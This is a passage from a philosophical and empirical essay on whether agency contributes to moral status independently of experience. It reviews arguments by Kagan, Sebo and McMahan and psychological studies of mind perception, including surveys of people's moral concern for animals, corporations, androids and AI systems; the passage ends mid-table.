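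Kagan's two steps don't show that agency is one of the relevant features. Someone who thinks experience is the only one could accept both steps and conclude that beings with a greater capacity for experience matter more. Kagan also argues from fairness. Many people think we should give priority to whoever is worst off. If mice had the same status as people, we would then have to help mice first, presumably because even a thriving mouse has less good in its life than most people. Kagan finds this implausible. Sebo is willing to accept this conclusion, and distrusts intuitions like Kagan's because people underestimate animals' minds and would have to change their lives if animals mattered more. But even if Kagan is right that mice have a lower status than people, the reason could be their more limited experience.

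### Infants and people with cognitive disabilities

If agency raises moral status, some humans may have higher status than others, just as some species would. A newborn can plan less than a grown dog, and some people may never be able to plan much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* discusses people with *radical cognitive disabilities*, which limit or prevent the development of capacities like practical reasoning and awareness of oneself over time. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone lacks these capacities. Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone does, but McMahan thinks it very likely because the brain develops gradually and can stop developing early.

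Medical researchers carry out painful and often fatal experiments on primates. But they may enrol people with cognitive disabilities in potentially harmful research only if the participants are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and their legal representatives agree. These protections apply even to a person who understands no more about the research than a monkey would. This difference in treatment would be hard to justify if moral status depended on agency.

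Kagan accepts that people with the most severe impairments may have a lower status than other humans, because being a person in his sense requires more developed mental capacities. He tries to soften this conclusion by arguing that they could have been persons, which he calls *modal personhood*, and that this gives them a higher status than an animal with the same abilities. DeGrazia asks why having had bad luck should give anyone moral status. Joel Feinberg argued that merely having the potential for an attribute doesn't entitle a being to be treated as if it already had it, which is an objection to basing a newborn's status on its future abilities.

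A similar objection applies to the view that only experience counts. Suppose a severely disabled woman and a pig can feel exactly the same things. That view implies that they matter equally, which many people would find just as hard to accept. The belief that all humans are equal and rank above all other animals is a problem for both accounts, so the objection doesn't clearly favour experience over agency. The no-contribution claim removes one source of inequality between humans, but others remain if beings with richer experience matter more.

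### Equal status, larger interests and different duties

One reply is that agency matters only up to a threshold, above which everyone has the same status. Kagan suggests that moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and motivation, who couldn't apply a system with many levels of status. He expects about half a dozen levels at most, with all ordinary adults on the same level. The most severely impaired people might still be on a lower one.

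Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum propose a more inclusive threshold. A being meets it if, with help from someone rearing it, it could take part in incomplete versions of typical adult human activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this threshold still excludes people with the most significant impairments.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises a problem for any threshold that makes a large difference to moral status. Suppose the threshold is 5 on some scale of ability. A being at 4 might have a status of 4, while a being at 6 has a status of 10. There is no principled reason to put the threshold at exactly 5, so it shouldn't matter this much which side a being is on. The paper concludes that status can rise only moderately at a threshold, and that nobody can consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that they matter far more than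 other animals. However large the rise, a threshold of agency is incompatible with the no-contribution claim, because agency makes a difference at the threshold even if it makes none above it.

Sebo thinks that every being that matters at all has the same status, but that a human may have more well-being at stake than a mouse. Agency might affect how much a being has to lose without making each unit of its well-being count for more. For example, someone with a ten-year project can lose ten years' work. This is compatible with the no-contribution claim if that claim is about status and not the size of a being's interests. Equal status doesn't guarantee equal treatment, though, because others could still give less weight to the lives of people with severe cognitive disabilities if those people have a weaker interest in survival.

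McMahan makes a judgment about one case that the size of the interests at stake can't explain. A 20-year-old will die within twelve hours unless she receives an organ. Surgeons could take one from a young pig that would otherwise live for ten years, or from a dying man who has a few days left, no friends or relatives and no important projects to finish. The man refuses to be killed. The pig has more to lose, but McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill it.

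Perhaps agency changes what we owe a being, not how much it matters. This fits Mogensen's distinction between respecting people and promoting their welfare. An adult can refuse an operation that would help her. A newborn can't consent or refuse, so its parents and doctors have to decide what is best for it, but it doesn't matter less because of this. A duty to respect refusals would also explain why the surgeons can't use the dying man.

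But suppose the dying patient were a newborn with only a few days to live. The newborn can't refuse, and it has less to lose than the pig, yet few people would let the surgeons take its organ. If they are right, the reason must be something other than the newborn's agency. Its present experience isn't obviously the reason either, since a young pig may be able to feel just as much.

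## Evidence that moral concern goes with attributed experience

Philosophers who argue about newborns, pigs and robots mostly rely on their own intuitions and those of their colleagues. Psychologists have put simpler questions to thousands of people, and the answers are the main support for the association claim, that people show more concern for beings to which they attribute more experience. According to Theriault and Young, early work in this tradition went further, linking moral standing almost exclusively to experience and using agency to explain who is responsible. This stronger conclusion needs much better evidence than the association claim does.

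### Thirteen characters

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online questionnaires about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling.

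In each questionnaire, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single topic, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain, or which was more capable of making plans and working towards goals. Eighteen questionnaires covered mental capacities like these, and six covered the respondent's own judgments, such as which character they liked more.

The researchers averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that would explain why some scores rise and fall together, and found two. The first, which they called Experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, Agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Adult humans scored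 high on both. Respondents credited God with a lot of agency but little experience, and Kismet with some agency but hardly any experience.

One questionnaire measured concern by having respondents choose which of two characters it would be more painful for them to harm, if they were forced to harm one. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated much more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Answers about which character would deserve more punishment for causing a person's death correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22).

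This is good evidence for the association claim, at least for these characters. But the question about harm was about how bad the respondent would feel, which isn't quite how much the character matters. Someone might find it harder to hurt a puppy than a stranger and still think that the stranger matters more. Respondents were also asked which of two characters they would save if something were about to destroy all trace of both, and which they would make happy if they could choose only one. These questions seem at least as close to moral concern, and the answers were related to both factors. The reported correlations with these two questions, with liking a character and with thinking it has a soul range from 0.38 to 0.72. So experience goes with concern on all of these questions, whereas agency seems unimportant mainly when the question is about how bad it would feel to do harm.

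### What 88% and 8% mean

Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the capacity scores and agency for 8%. These percentages describe how well each factor summarises the ratings of mental capacities. They don't measure the relative importance of experience and agency to moral concern.

They also describe the factors at an early stage of the analysis. The technique first extracts the single dimension that captures the most variation, which here was probably something like having more or less of a mind in general. The researchers then *rotated* the factors, which redistributes the variation between them so that each capacity belongs as clearly as possible to one or the other. Gray and colleagues' supplementary table lists how strongly each capacity was related to each rotated factor. Squaring those figures and adding them up for each factor shows that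 each accounts for about 48% of the variation.

The table also shows that the Experience factor is not a pure measure of what philosophers call phenomenal states. In the questionnaire on consciousness, respondents judged which character was more capable of "having experiences and being aware of things". Their answers were almost equally related to Experience (0.71) and Agency (0.69), as were the answers about pride.

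There may be only one factor. The three studies in *Expanding the Mind Club* asked 270 people in total about a wider range of 40 humans, animals and other things, and found that a single dimension captured 82–84% of the variation in their answers. If ratings of feeling and planning rise and fall together that closely, we can't learn much from correlations across ordinary examples about which one people care about.

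### How uncertain is 0.26?

The survey had 2,040 respondents, but its correlations are between the average scores of 13 characters, so the sample size for calculating the correlations' uncertainty is 13. More respondents would have made each character's average more accurate without adding any characters.

The usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a correlation r starts by converting it to a scale on which sampling error is roughly the same size for every value:

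z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.26, this gives z = 0.266. The standard error is 1/√(13 − 3) = 0.316, and 1.96 standard errors is 0.620. The interval is therefore −0.354 to 0.886 on the z scale, or −0.34 to 0.71 when converted back to correlations. The data are compatible with a moderate negative relationship between agency and reluctance to harm, no relationship, or a strong positive one. The same calculation for experience gives an interval of 0.56 to 0.95, so the relationship between experience and reluctance to harm is clearly positive, though its size is uncertain.

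The interval is only approximate, because its calculation assumes a random sample of characters and the researchers chose them by hand. Even so, the study can't show that agency contributes nothing.

Its best estimate even points against the no-contribution claim. That claim is about beings whose experience is the same, so the relevant figure is the correlation between agency and reluctance to harm when experience is held constant. The rotation method keeps the two factors uncorrelated, so this correlation is 0.26/√(1 − 0.85²), or about 0.49. It is higher than 0.26 because experience already accounts for 72% of the variation in reluctance to harm (0.85 squared), and the further 7% that agency accounts for is about a quarter of what remains. With so few characters, the interval around 0.49 is again very wide, from about −0.11 to 0.83.

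A single character as unusual as God can also change a correlation based on 13 points. If respondents said harming God would not be painful because they thought God could not be harmed, their answers would have lowered the correlation with agency without showing that they thought God unimportant.

The study is also limited because the people who rated the characters' capacities were mostly not the people who answered the question about harm. The correlation shows that people generally find it more painful to harm characters rated as feeling more. It doesn't show that someone who thinks frogs feel a lot is more reluctant to hurt a frog than someone who thinks they feel little. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) reviews a later survey that compared individuals. Respondents with higher scores on a psychopathy questionnaire attributed less experience to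 adults, children and animals. This suggests that the association also holds between people, but the evidence is indirect because a psychopathy score doesn't measure concern for any particular being.

### Corporations that want but don't feel

If people distinguish feeling from agency, they should think that some things have plans but no feelings. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz proposed that corporations are an example. They asked people to rate how natural ten sentences about the fictional Acme Corporation sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Average ratings were between 5.2 and 6.6 for sentences about states such as belief, intention and knowledge, and between 2.1 and 4.7 for sentences about states such as joy, depression and excruciating pain.

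Knobe and Prinz then tried to isolate the effect of the word "feeling". People found it fairly natural to say that Acme was upset about a court's recent ruling (5.3) but strange to say that it was feeling upset (1.9). The results for regret were similar. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to corporations.

Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, offer a simpler explanation. "Acme is experiencing great joy" may sound odd because a corporation can't do what joyful beings do, such as smile, laugh or wag a tail. When they asked students about sentences that attributed only behaviour to Acme, the students found it natural for Acme to sue a competitor or build a factory (6.2 and 6.7) but not to eat a burrito or walk the dog (1.2 and 1.7). This gap was about as large as the one between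 sentences about thinking and sentences about feeling, although nobody needs a concept of consciousness to judge the sentences about behaviour.

Sytsma and Machery also noticed that the sentences about being upset differed in more than the word "feeling". One said that Acme was upset *about the court's recent ruling*, while the other said only that it was "feeling upset". When they moved the phrase about the ruling to the other sentence, the difference reversed, with "is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" averaging 3.9 and "is upset" averaging 3.0. This reversal narrowly missed statistical significance, but the large effect Knobe and Prinz had found was gone.

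In another experiment, a stockbroker explains that a company is depressed in the sense that it has stopped its projects to reflect on its mistakes. Adding "feeling" again made almost no difference, with averages of 4.1 for "is depressed" and 4.0 for "is feeling depressed". Only 48 people took part, though. The researchers calculated that they had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

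Knobe and Prinz also had evidence that a human body isn't required. They described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When people were asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, their answers averaged 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Sytsma and Machery reply that the chair, unlike a corporation, is an individual that can behave as a happy or sad person would.

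Other researchers have found reasons for caution. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian repeated the comparison in Hong Kong and found that people there were also less willing to attribute feelings to groups than to individuals. The gap was smaller than among Americans, so the reluctance depends partly on culture. Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben tested whether researchers' expectations could shape the results. They told some student experimenters to expect one pattern of intuitions about groups and others to expect the opposite, then asked them to write the test sentences. When members of the public rated how natural the sentences sounded, the results differed according to what the writers had been told to expect. An experimenter can therefore influence the outcome without meeting any participants, by choosing slightly odder examples for one side.

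None of these studies measured moral concern, so they are not direct evidence for or against the association claim. But they raise doubts about what "attributed experience" is. If people decide whether something has feelings by imagining how it would behave, a correlation between attributed experience and concern might really be a correlation between lifelike behaviour and concern.

Even the word "pain" may not mean a feeling to everyone. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* describes an experiment about soldiers who are badly injured in battle but say they feel nothing until the fighting is over. About 70% of participants said that such a soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it. Most philosophers would say that an unfelt pain is impossible. Someone who thinks of pain as a condition of the body might therefore rate an animal as highly capable of pain without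 considering what it feels. Later experiments suggest that the answers depend a good deal on context, so the finding is a reason to ask about feelings explicitly, but not a reason to dismiss every rating of pain.

Corporations aren't the only things that seem to have agency without feeling. Knobe reports that when researchers compared God with Google, people gave exactly the same pattern of answers for both. He adds that nobody has a unified theory of why people think some things can have many psychological states without feeling anything.

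### Brains, chips and an android

Comparing individuals avoids some of the difficulties with corporations. Huebner asked 95 people each about one of four beings: a human with an ordinary brain, a human with a computer chip for a brain, a robot with a human brain, or a robot with a chip. They rated how far they agreed that the being held a simple belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and that it felt pain.

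People's willingness to attribute the belief did not differ significantly between the four beings. But people were significantly more willing to attribute pain to the ordinary human than to any of the others. Only 11 of 25 people agreed that the human with a chip felt pain, and 9 of 23 agreed that the robot with a brain did. In a second experiment, Huebner asked 109 people about an emotion instead of pain. They attributed it more readily to the ordinary human than to either being with a chip, but the difference between the ordinary human and the robot with a brain was not significant.

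This gives less support than it seems to for the view that people require the right kind of body for feeling but not for belief. That view needs evidence that the type of being affects attributions of feeling more than attributions of belief (a statistical interaction), and neither experiment found a significant one. The effect may be about the same size for pain and belief even if it is significant only for pain.

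Huebner and Prinz also ran a study that did ask a moral question. In the scenario, a scientist turns off an android and erases its program without asking permission. The android feels pain when damaged in one version, and has hopes, fears and other emotional feelings in the other. In both, it looks and behaves like an ordinary human. Participants rated the scientist's action from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden). The average was 3.10 for the android with pain and 3.21 for the android with emotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

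The study compares two kinds of experience and doesn't vary the android's agency. Any effect of agency on moral judgments would raise both averages by the same amount, so averages of 3.10 and 3.21 are consistent with a large effect or none. Testing the effect of agency would require a third android that felt the same things but couldn't, for instance, make plans. Testing the effect of experience would require one that behaved the same way but felt nothing.

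The study also does not show that pain and emotion count equally. It had 89 participants, and if the two groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the difference between their averages runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.9. The study could therefore have missed a difference of half a point on the seven-point scale. Both averages were on the permissible side of the midpoint, which is surprising if an android's feelings are enough to make people think it matters morally. Some participants may not have believed that the android felt anything, or may have thought that a painless shutdown did it no harm.

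### Robots, chatbots and a river

A more recent survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), covers far more machines and lets researchers consider the two factors together. In it, 975 people in the United States each rated 13 things from a list of 26. The list included 14 AI systems, among them ChatGPT, Siri, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and Jennie, a robotic companion puppy. It also included humans, animals, a corporation, a river and a few objects such as a rock.

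Participants used scales from 0 to 100. They rated each thing's agency by its ability to plan and control itself, and its experience by its ability to feel pain and pleasure. The researchers measured *moral patiency* by asking how wrong it would be to harm the thing and how much it deserved moral concern.

Two of the AI systems illustrate the general pattern. Cicero, which Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, had the highest average for agency of any AI system, at 39, while Jennie had the lowest, at 22. But Jennie had the highest averages for experience, at 17, and moral patiency, at 36. Cicero's average for moral patiency was significantly lower.

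Ladak and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how attributed experience and agency were each related to moral patiency when the other was held constant. Among the AI systems, people who attributed more experience to a system also attributed more moral patiency to it. The same was true of agency, but the effect of experience was more than twice as large. This result supports the association claim with individual people's ratings, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the 2007 survey. It also counts against the descriptive version of the no-contribution claim, because agency still predicted moral patiency with attributed experience held constant.

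The evidence against the no-contribution claim is far from conclusive. The measure of experience covered only pain and pleasure. Someone who thinks Cicero is good at planning may also suspect that it is conscious in some other way, and may care about it for that reason. The effect of that suspicion would then appear in the regression as an effect of agency. The results for AI systems also may not apply to animals or people, because the researchers found a stronger link between agency and moral patiency for AI systems than for everything else on the list.

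The link between attributed experience and moral concern could have other explanations too. Jennie looks like a puppy and is meant to be good company. These features may make people think it feels something and separately make them dislike the idea of hurting it. The two would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

The river is harder to explain if moral concern follows attributed mind. Participants thought it had less agency and less experience than Jennie, but they attributed considerably more moral patiency to it than to Jennie or any other AI system. As with Phelan and Waytz's example of pollution, this would count against the claim that people treat experience as necessary for moral concern if participants were concerned about the river for its own sake. But harming a river usually harms the fish in it and the people who drink from it, and the survey didn't ask for whose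 sake the harm would be wrong.

### When concern comes first

The association claim could be true whether concern or attributed experience comes first. People may care about lobsters because they believe lobsters feel pain, or they may believe lobsters feel pain because they already care about them. Suppose photographs of a seal pup make people want to protect it, and wanting to protect it makes them think it has richer feelings. Concern and attributed experience would then go together even if beliefs about feelings never influenced concern.

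Jack and Robbins tested whether the mental capacities people attribute to a creature affect their moral concern for it, and whether concern affects the capacities they attribute. Their first two studies varied what people read about a creature's mental capacities, and their third and fourth varied moral concern. Greater concern led people to attribute more mental capacities, and it raised attributions of experience more than attributions of agency. This result is consistent with the claim that concern and attributed experience are associated, and it helps explain the association. But concern's effect on attributed experience probably accounts for some of the correlation in surveys, so we can't use the size of that correlation to infer how much believing that a being feels would increase people's concern for it. Because concern affects attributed experience more than attributed agency, the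 surveys could also make experience look like the more important cause of concern even if the two contribute equally.

These results are about what people believe, so they do not directly support Gough's proposal that a being's moral status helps determine whether it is in fact conscious.

Factors other than concern can also raise attributions of mind. Theriault and Young describe an experiment in which people watched videos of robots doing tasks such as clearing dishes from a table. Some participants earned money for correctly predicting what the robot would do next, while others just watched. Those who made predictions attributed more mind to the robots, on a measure that included consciousness and emotions as well as intentions. Trying to predict what a machine will do may therefore make it seem more capable of feeling, even if nobody has any reason to care about it.

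Seeing someone do harm can have a similar effect. Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner told people about victims we don't normally think of as conscious: a patient in a vegetative state, a robot and a corpse. People attributed more of a mind to these victims if someone had deliberately harmed them than if no one had. The researchers propose that when people see apparent cruelty, they expect someone to suffer from it. In their 2012 review, Gray and colleagues use the term *dyadic completion* for the general tendency to look for a victim when we see a wrongdoer and for someone to blame when we see suffering.

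This effect could produce an association between concern and attributed experience among beings whose minds are in doubt. It also makes some examples hard to interpret. When the visitor in Kagan's story is about to cut open the small robot, the threat may lead readers to suspect that the robot can feel. If so, their objection doesn't show that they would protect a being they firmly believed could not feel.

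Ward and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary human victims, to whom people attributed *less* mind when they had been harmed. This fits other research on how people excuse cruelty. The 2012 review describes a study in which prison staff who took part in executions dehumanised inmates more than guards and support staff did. It also describes an experiment in which researchers assigned people to eat either beef jerky or cashews, then asked them to rate the minds of cows. Those who had eaten the beef attributed less mind to cows. Because the researchers decided who ate what, the difference can't be due to beef eaters already having a lower opinion of cows. Here, too, low concern and low attributed mind go together, but at least partly because people adjust their beliefs to suit what they have done.

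People can also accept that an animal is clever but give this less weight. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan found that intelligence considerably affects how much people say animals matter in general. Participants attributed more moral standing to tapirs or a fictional animal when told that the animals were intelligent. Similar information about pigs, which many of the participants would have eaten, had no such effect.

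Intelligence is closer to agency than to experience, so the findings on tapirs and the fictional animal are some evidence against the view that people's concern depends on experience alone. The evidence is not decisive, because people who learn that an animal is intelligent may also conclude that it feels more. The finding on pigs suggests that the link between attributed mental capacities and concern weakens when caring would be inconvenient. If this is also true of attributed experience, the strength of the association will depend on which animals researchers ask about. The 2007 survey included a frog, a pet dog and a wild chimpanzee, but no pig, cow or chicken.

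## Experiments that vary experience and agency separately

Experimenters can test whether beliefs about a creature's mind affect people's concern for it by controlling what people read about the creature. Surveys can't settle this. In a *factorial experiment*, experimenters vary two or more things independently. They might describe one creature that can both feel and plan, one that can only feel, one that can only plan, and one that can do neither. If they assign the descriptions to readers at random, they can measure how much the ability to plan changes people's concern for a creature that feels and for one that doesn't.

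However, experimenters control only how a creature is described, not what people believe about it. A reader may doubt that the creature feels nothing, or assume that anything clever enough to plan must also feel.

In the two studies where Jack and Robbins varied the description of a creature's mental capacities, moral concern for it depended primarily on attributed experience, such as feelings and conscious awareness, rather than on attributed agency, such as thoughts and free will. Because the researchers chose the descriptions, these results are better evidence than a correlation would be that attributed experience helps cause moral concern.

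But concern can depend primarily on experience and still depend partly on agency. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 7, people's concern averages 2 for a creature with neither capacity, 2.5 for one that can only plan, 5 for one that can only feel, and 5.5 for one that can do both. Experience then adds 3 points and agency adds half a point, so the no-contribution claim is false even though concern depends primarily on experience. A study that detects an effect of experience but none of agency may have been too small to detect half a point.

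*The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave a being was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was. This makes it less likely that the association is peculiar to Western countries but, as before, it doesn't show that other factors have no influence.

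### Monkeys and aliens

Sytsma and Machery define experience as the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and agency as complexity of cognition and lifestyle. Theriault and Young summarise three experiments in which Sytsma and Machery asked people about lethal research on monkeys, on a newly discovered alien species and on a single alien.

| Possible victim | Did experience increase opposition? | Did agency increase opposition? |
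|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | Yes | No effect found |
| An alien species | No effect found | Yes |
| A single alien | Yes, slightly | Yes |

The monkey experiment found no effect of agency, as earlier research would suggest. The alien experiments are the most direct challenge to the descriptive version of the no-contribution claim. They varied agency separately from experience, so the extra opposition can't have come from a difference in how much pain or pleasure the researchers said the aliens could feel. The claim is about every kind of being, so if agency raises concern for aliens, the claim is false as a general account of people's judgments, even if it is true of their judgments about monkeys.

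A defender could reply that people infer feelings from civilisation. Participants may have assumed that aliens with complicated lives also love their children and fear death, and so have been responding to attributed experience. But if only attributed feeling mattered, being told outright that the aliens could feel should have raised concern at least as much as learning that they had a civilisation. Instead, information about pain and pleasure made no difference to judgments about the alien species. Participants may have ignored that information and relied on the civilisation, perhaps because they couldn't believe that such sophisticated beings felt nothing. However, they did respond to information about experience when the victims were monkeys.

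The reply is stronger if it is about experiences other than pain and pleasure. An alien that thinks and plans but feels neither could still be conscious, which would make it a Vulcan rather than a zombie. Participants may have assumed that aliens with more complex minds also had richer conscious thoughts, and cared about those aliens for that reason. The results would then be evidence against the view that only attributed pleasure and pain matter, but not against the no-contribution claim, which counts conscious thought as experience. To rule this out, the researchers would have to know what else participants thought the aliens experienced.

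Another possible reply is that a species isn't an individual. Wiping out a sophisticated species would also destroy its languages and customs, and people may object to that loss as they would to burning down a library. The experiment with a single alien counts against this explanation, because agency still made a difference. The distinction between species and individuals better explains why experience made no difference for the species but had a small effect for the single alien. Theriault and Young suggest that experience may matter more to people's judgments about individuals than about groups. But killing a single alien could still leave its family grieving or provoke a war, and a participant who objected for these reasons would not be showing concern for the alien's own sake.

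It's also unclear why agency would matter for aliens but not for monkeys. People may find it easy to imagine aliens whose lives are as complex as ours or as simple as a jellyfish's, but hard to imagine a monkey very different from other monkeys. If so, the alien experiments compared a larger difference in agency. Alternatively, people may have firm opinions about how monkeys should be treated that a few sentences about their intelligence can't change.

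Theriault and Young suggest that agency might affect moral standing because, when a being we consider rational complains of mistreatment, we have to address the complaint or justify ignoring it. A child who complains about having to eat broccoli doesn't have the same authority. They also describe Sytsma and Machery's historical example, a debate at Valladolid in 1550–51 about whether the Spanish could rightfully enslave the indigenous people of the Americas. The two sides argued over how civilised these people were, not whether they could suffer. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that they were uncivilised, while Bartolomé de las Casas pointed to their sophisticated societies, languages and laws.

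In another of Theriault and Young's examples, taken from a Douglas Adams novel, a restaurant serves an animal bred to want to be eaten and to say so clearly. Arthur Dent, a human diner, is disgusted and asks for a green salad. The animal's consent seems to matter, but not enough to satisfy him.

If agency works this way, the alien experiments may show only that people think agency affects what we owe a being, not how much the being matters. Participants may have assumed that a sophisticated alien would refuse to take part in lethal research and that its refusal deserved respect. Asking them whether the research is acceptable can't show whether they reasoned this way or thought the alien mattered more.

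### Dangerous animals

An alien that can build a spaceship might also be able to attack us. In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argue that earlier research on moral standing focused on intelligence and the capacity for pain and pleasure, and overlooked whether a being is harmful or benevolent. They found that people gave harmful animals less moral standing, and that neither the animals' intelligence nor their capacity for pain and pleasure explained this. An animal's disposition to do harm mattered more than its agency in doing it. The effect was mainly due to participants' concern for human welfare.

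Suppose a venomous snake and a harmless one are equally intelligent and equally capable of pain. If people give the venomous one less moral standing, their concern depends on more than attributed experience. This doesn't refute the no-contribution claim, because being venomous isn't a form of agency, but anyone testing that claim needs to account for harmfulness.

Harmfulness could hide an effect of agency. If people gave an animal an extra point of concern for being clever but took a point away because cleverness made it more dangerous, an experiment would find no overall effect. An experiment could also overstate the effect of agency. If a description of a complex society makes aliens sound peaceful and cooperative, people may be responding to their good nature rather than their intelligence.

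*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six later studies in which people gave agents less moral standing because those agents had done harm. People also attributed less agency to them, which statistically accounted for the loss of standing. Doing harm may make an agent seem less capable of thought and self-control, and people may give less moral standing to agents who seem less capable. If so, the studies are further evidence that attributed agency contributes to moral concern. But people may instead lose sympathy for a cruel agent first and attribute less agency to them as a result, and statistical mediation alone can't rule this out.

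### Eleven features of artificial beings

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, used a *conjoint experiment*, a market research method for measuring how much each feature of a product affects people's choices. They showed 1,163 people in the United States 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The experiment covered 11 features, but each person saw only seven of them. Those seven stayed the same across all of that person's choices, while their levels varied randomly from one description to the next.

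Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". The table gives the effect of each, in percentage points, on the chance that people would choose a being as the one it would be more wrong to harm. The right-hand column gives the difference between the two higher levels, so that intelligence can be included. The researchers never described a being as having no intelligence, because many of the other features require some.

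| Feature | "Not at all" to "to a great extent" | "Somewhat" to "to a great extent" |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on moral judgments | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| Expressing emotions | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Recognising emotions | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| Cooperating with humans | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Trying to avoid damage | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Using human language | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Acting without human control | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Having a complex program | 9.1 | 3.6 |
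| Using intelligence to achieve goals | not tested | 8.4 |

The other two features were the being's body and its purpose. A human-like body added 15.9 points compared with no body, and people were more protective of social companions than of beings made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

The results don't appear to favour experience over agency. Acting on moral judgments and expressing emotions had the strongest effects, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Moral judgment is closer to agency, as the capacity for morality belonged to the Agency factor in the 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner. Intelligence, which the researchers illustrated with memory, learning and planning, had 70% of the effect of emotional expression when the comparison was limited to the two higher levels. Acting without human control had a smaller effect, but a being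 can do that with little ability to think.

The experiment doesn't refute the no-contribution claim either, because it varied what the beings did and not what they felt. Some people think an artificial being could never feel anything, so Ladak and colleagues described beings that "express" emotions rather than beings that have them. Participants could then decide whether the beings felt anything. Someone who read that a being acted on moral judgments might conclude that it had a conscience and could feel guilty. They would then be more concerned for the being because of the experience they attributed to it, although the description mentioned only its conduct. Such inferences were probably easiest for participants whose seven features didn't include emotional expression.

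The researchers think the results are mainly about *prosociality*, or being well disposed towards others. They count four of the five strongest features as prosocial: acting on moral judgments, expressing emotions, recognising them and cooperating. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and feel the most moral concern for machines that show good intentions. This fits the findings on harmful animals. It also explains why recognising emotions mattered more than avoiding damage, even though avoiding damage looks more like a sign of pain.

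The experiment also cannot show whether experience is necessary or sufficient for concern. Participants had to choose one of the two beings, even if they thought neither mattered for its own sake. The percentages therefore measure only which features made people favour one being over the other.

### Autonomous or sentient AI

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) come closer to the simple design with four descriptions in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants in total, they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Each trait raised moral consideration, but sentience raised it more, as the 2025 survey by Ladak and colleagues would suggest.

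The effect of autonomy appears to contradict the descriptive version of the no-contribution claim, but people also thought the AI was more sentient when it was described as autonomous, so autonomy may have raised moral consideration only by raising perceived sentience. Comparing the sizes of the effects could help settle this. Suppose that describing an AI as sentient raised its perceived sentience by 20 points and moral consideration by 10, while describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by 4 points. If moral consideration depended only on perceived sentience and rose in proportion to it, describing the AI as autonomous should raise moral consideration by 2 points. If moral consideration rose by 5 points instead, perceived sentience would not explain the other 3.

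The same problem affects the estimate for sentience, because describing an AI as sentient had an even greater effect on how autonomous people thought it was. Some of their concern for the AI may have been due to that.

Pauketat and colleagues also found that autonomy increased the perceived threat of AI more than sentience did. If people care less about things that threaten them, as the research on harmful animals suggests, this perceived threat may have masked part of autonomy's positive effect on moral concern.

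Their measure of moral consideration was also indirect. Participants read about one AI but answered questions about moral consideration and threat for AI in general. Someone might think that a particular sentient AI deserved protection without changing their opinion of other AIs. The experiments therefore show that describing one machine can change attitudes to machines in general, but they may underestimate how much the description affects concern for that machine.

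Other results on agency in machines are mixed. The conjoint study's review of earlier research mentions two experiments. In one, by Lima and colleagues, describing AIs and robots as "fully autonomous" increased support for giving them rights. In the other, by Lee (not the philosopher) and colleagues, robots received more moral consideration if they could feel, but not if they could think and reflect. The no-contribution claim predicts the second result. But the two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because thinking and governing oneself are different capacities.

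*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, compares a humanoid robot with a toy bear, which adults regard as almost equally unfeeling. Each of 156 adults read about someone pushing and insulting "Drew", who was a boy, the robot or the bear. They judged how much Drew was hurt and how much punishment the culprit deserved, and rated Drew's mental capacities. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 3.

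| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much Drew was hurt | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

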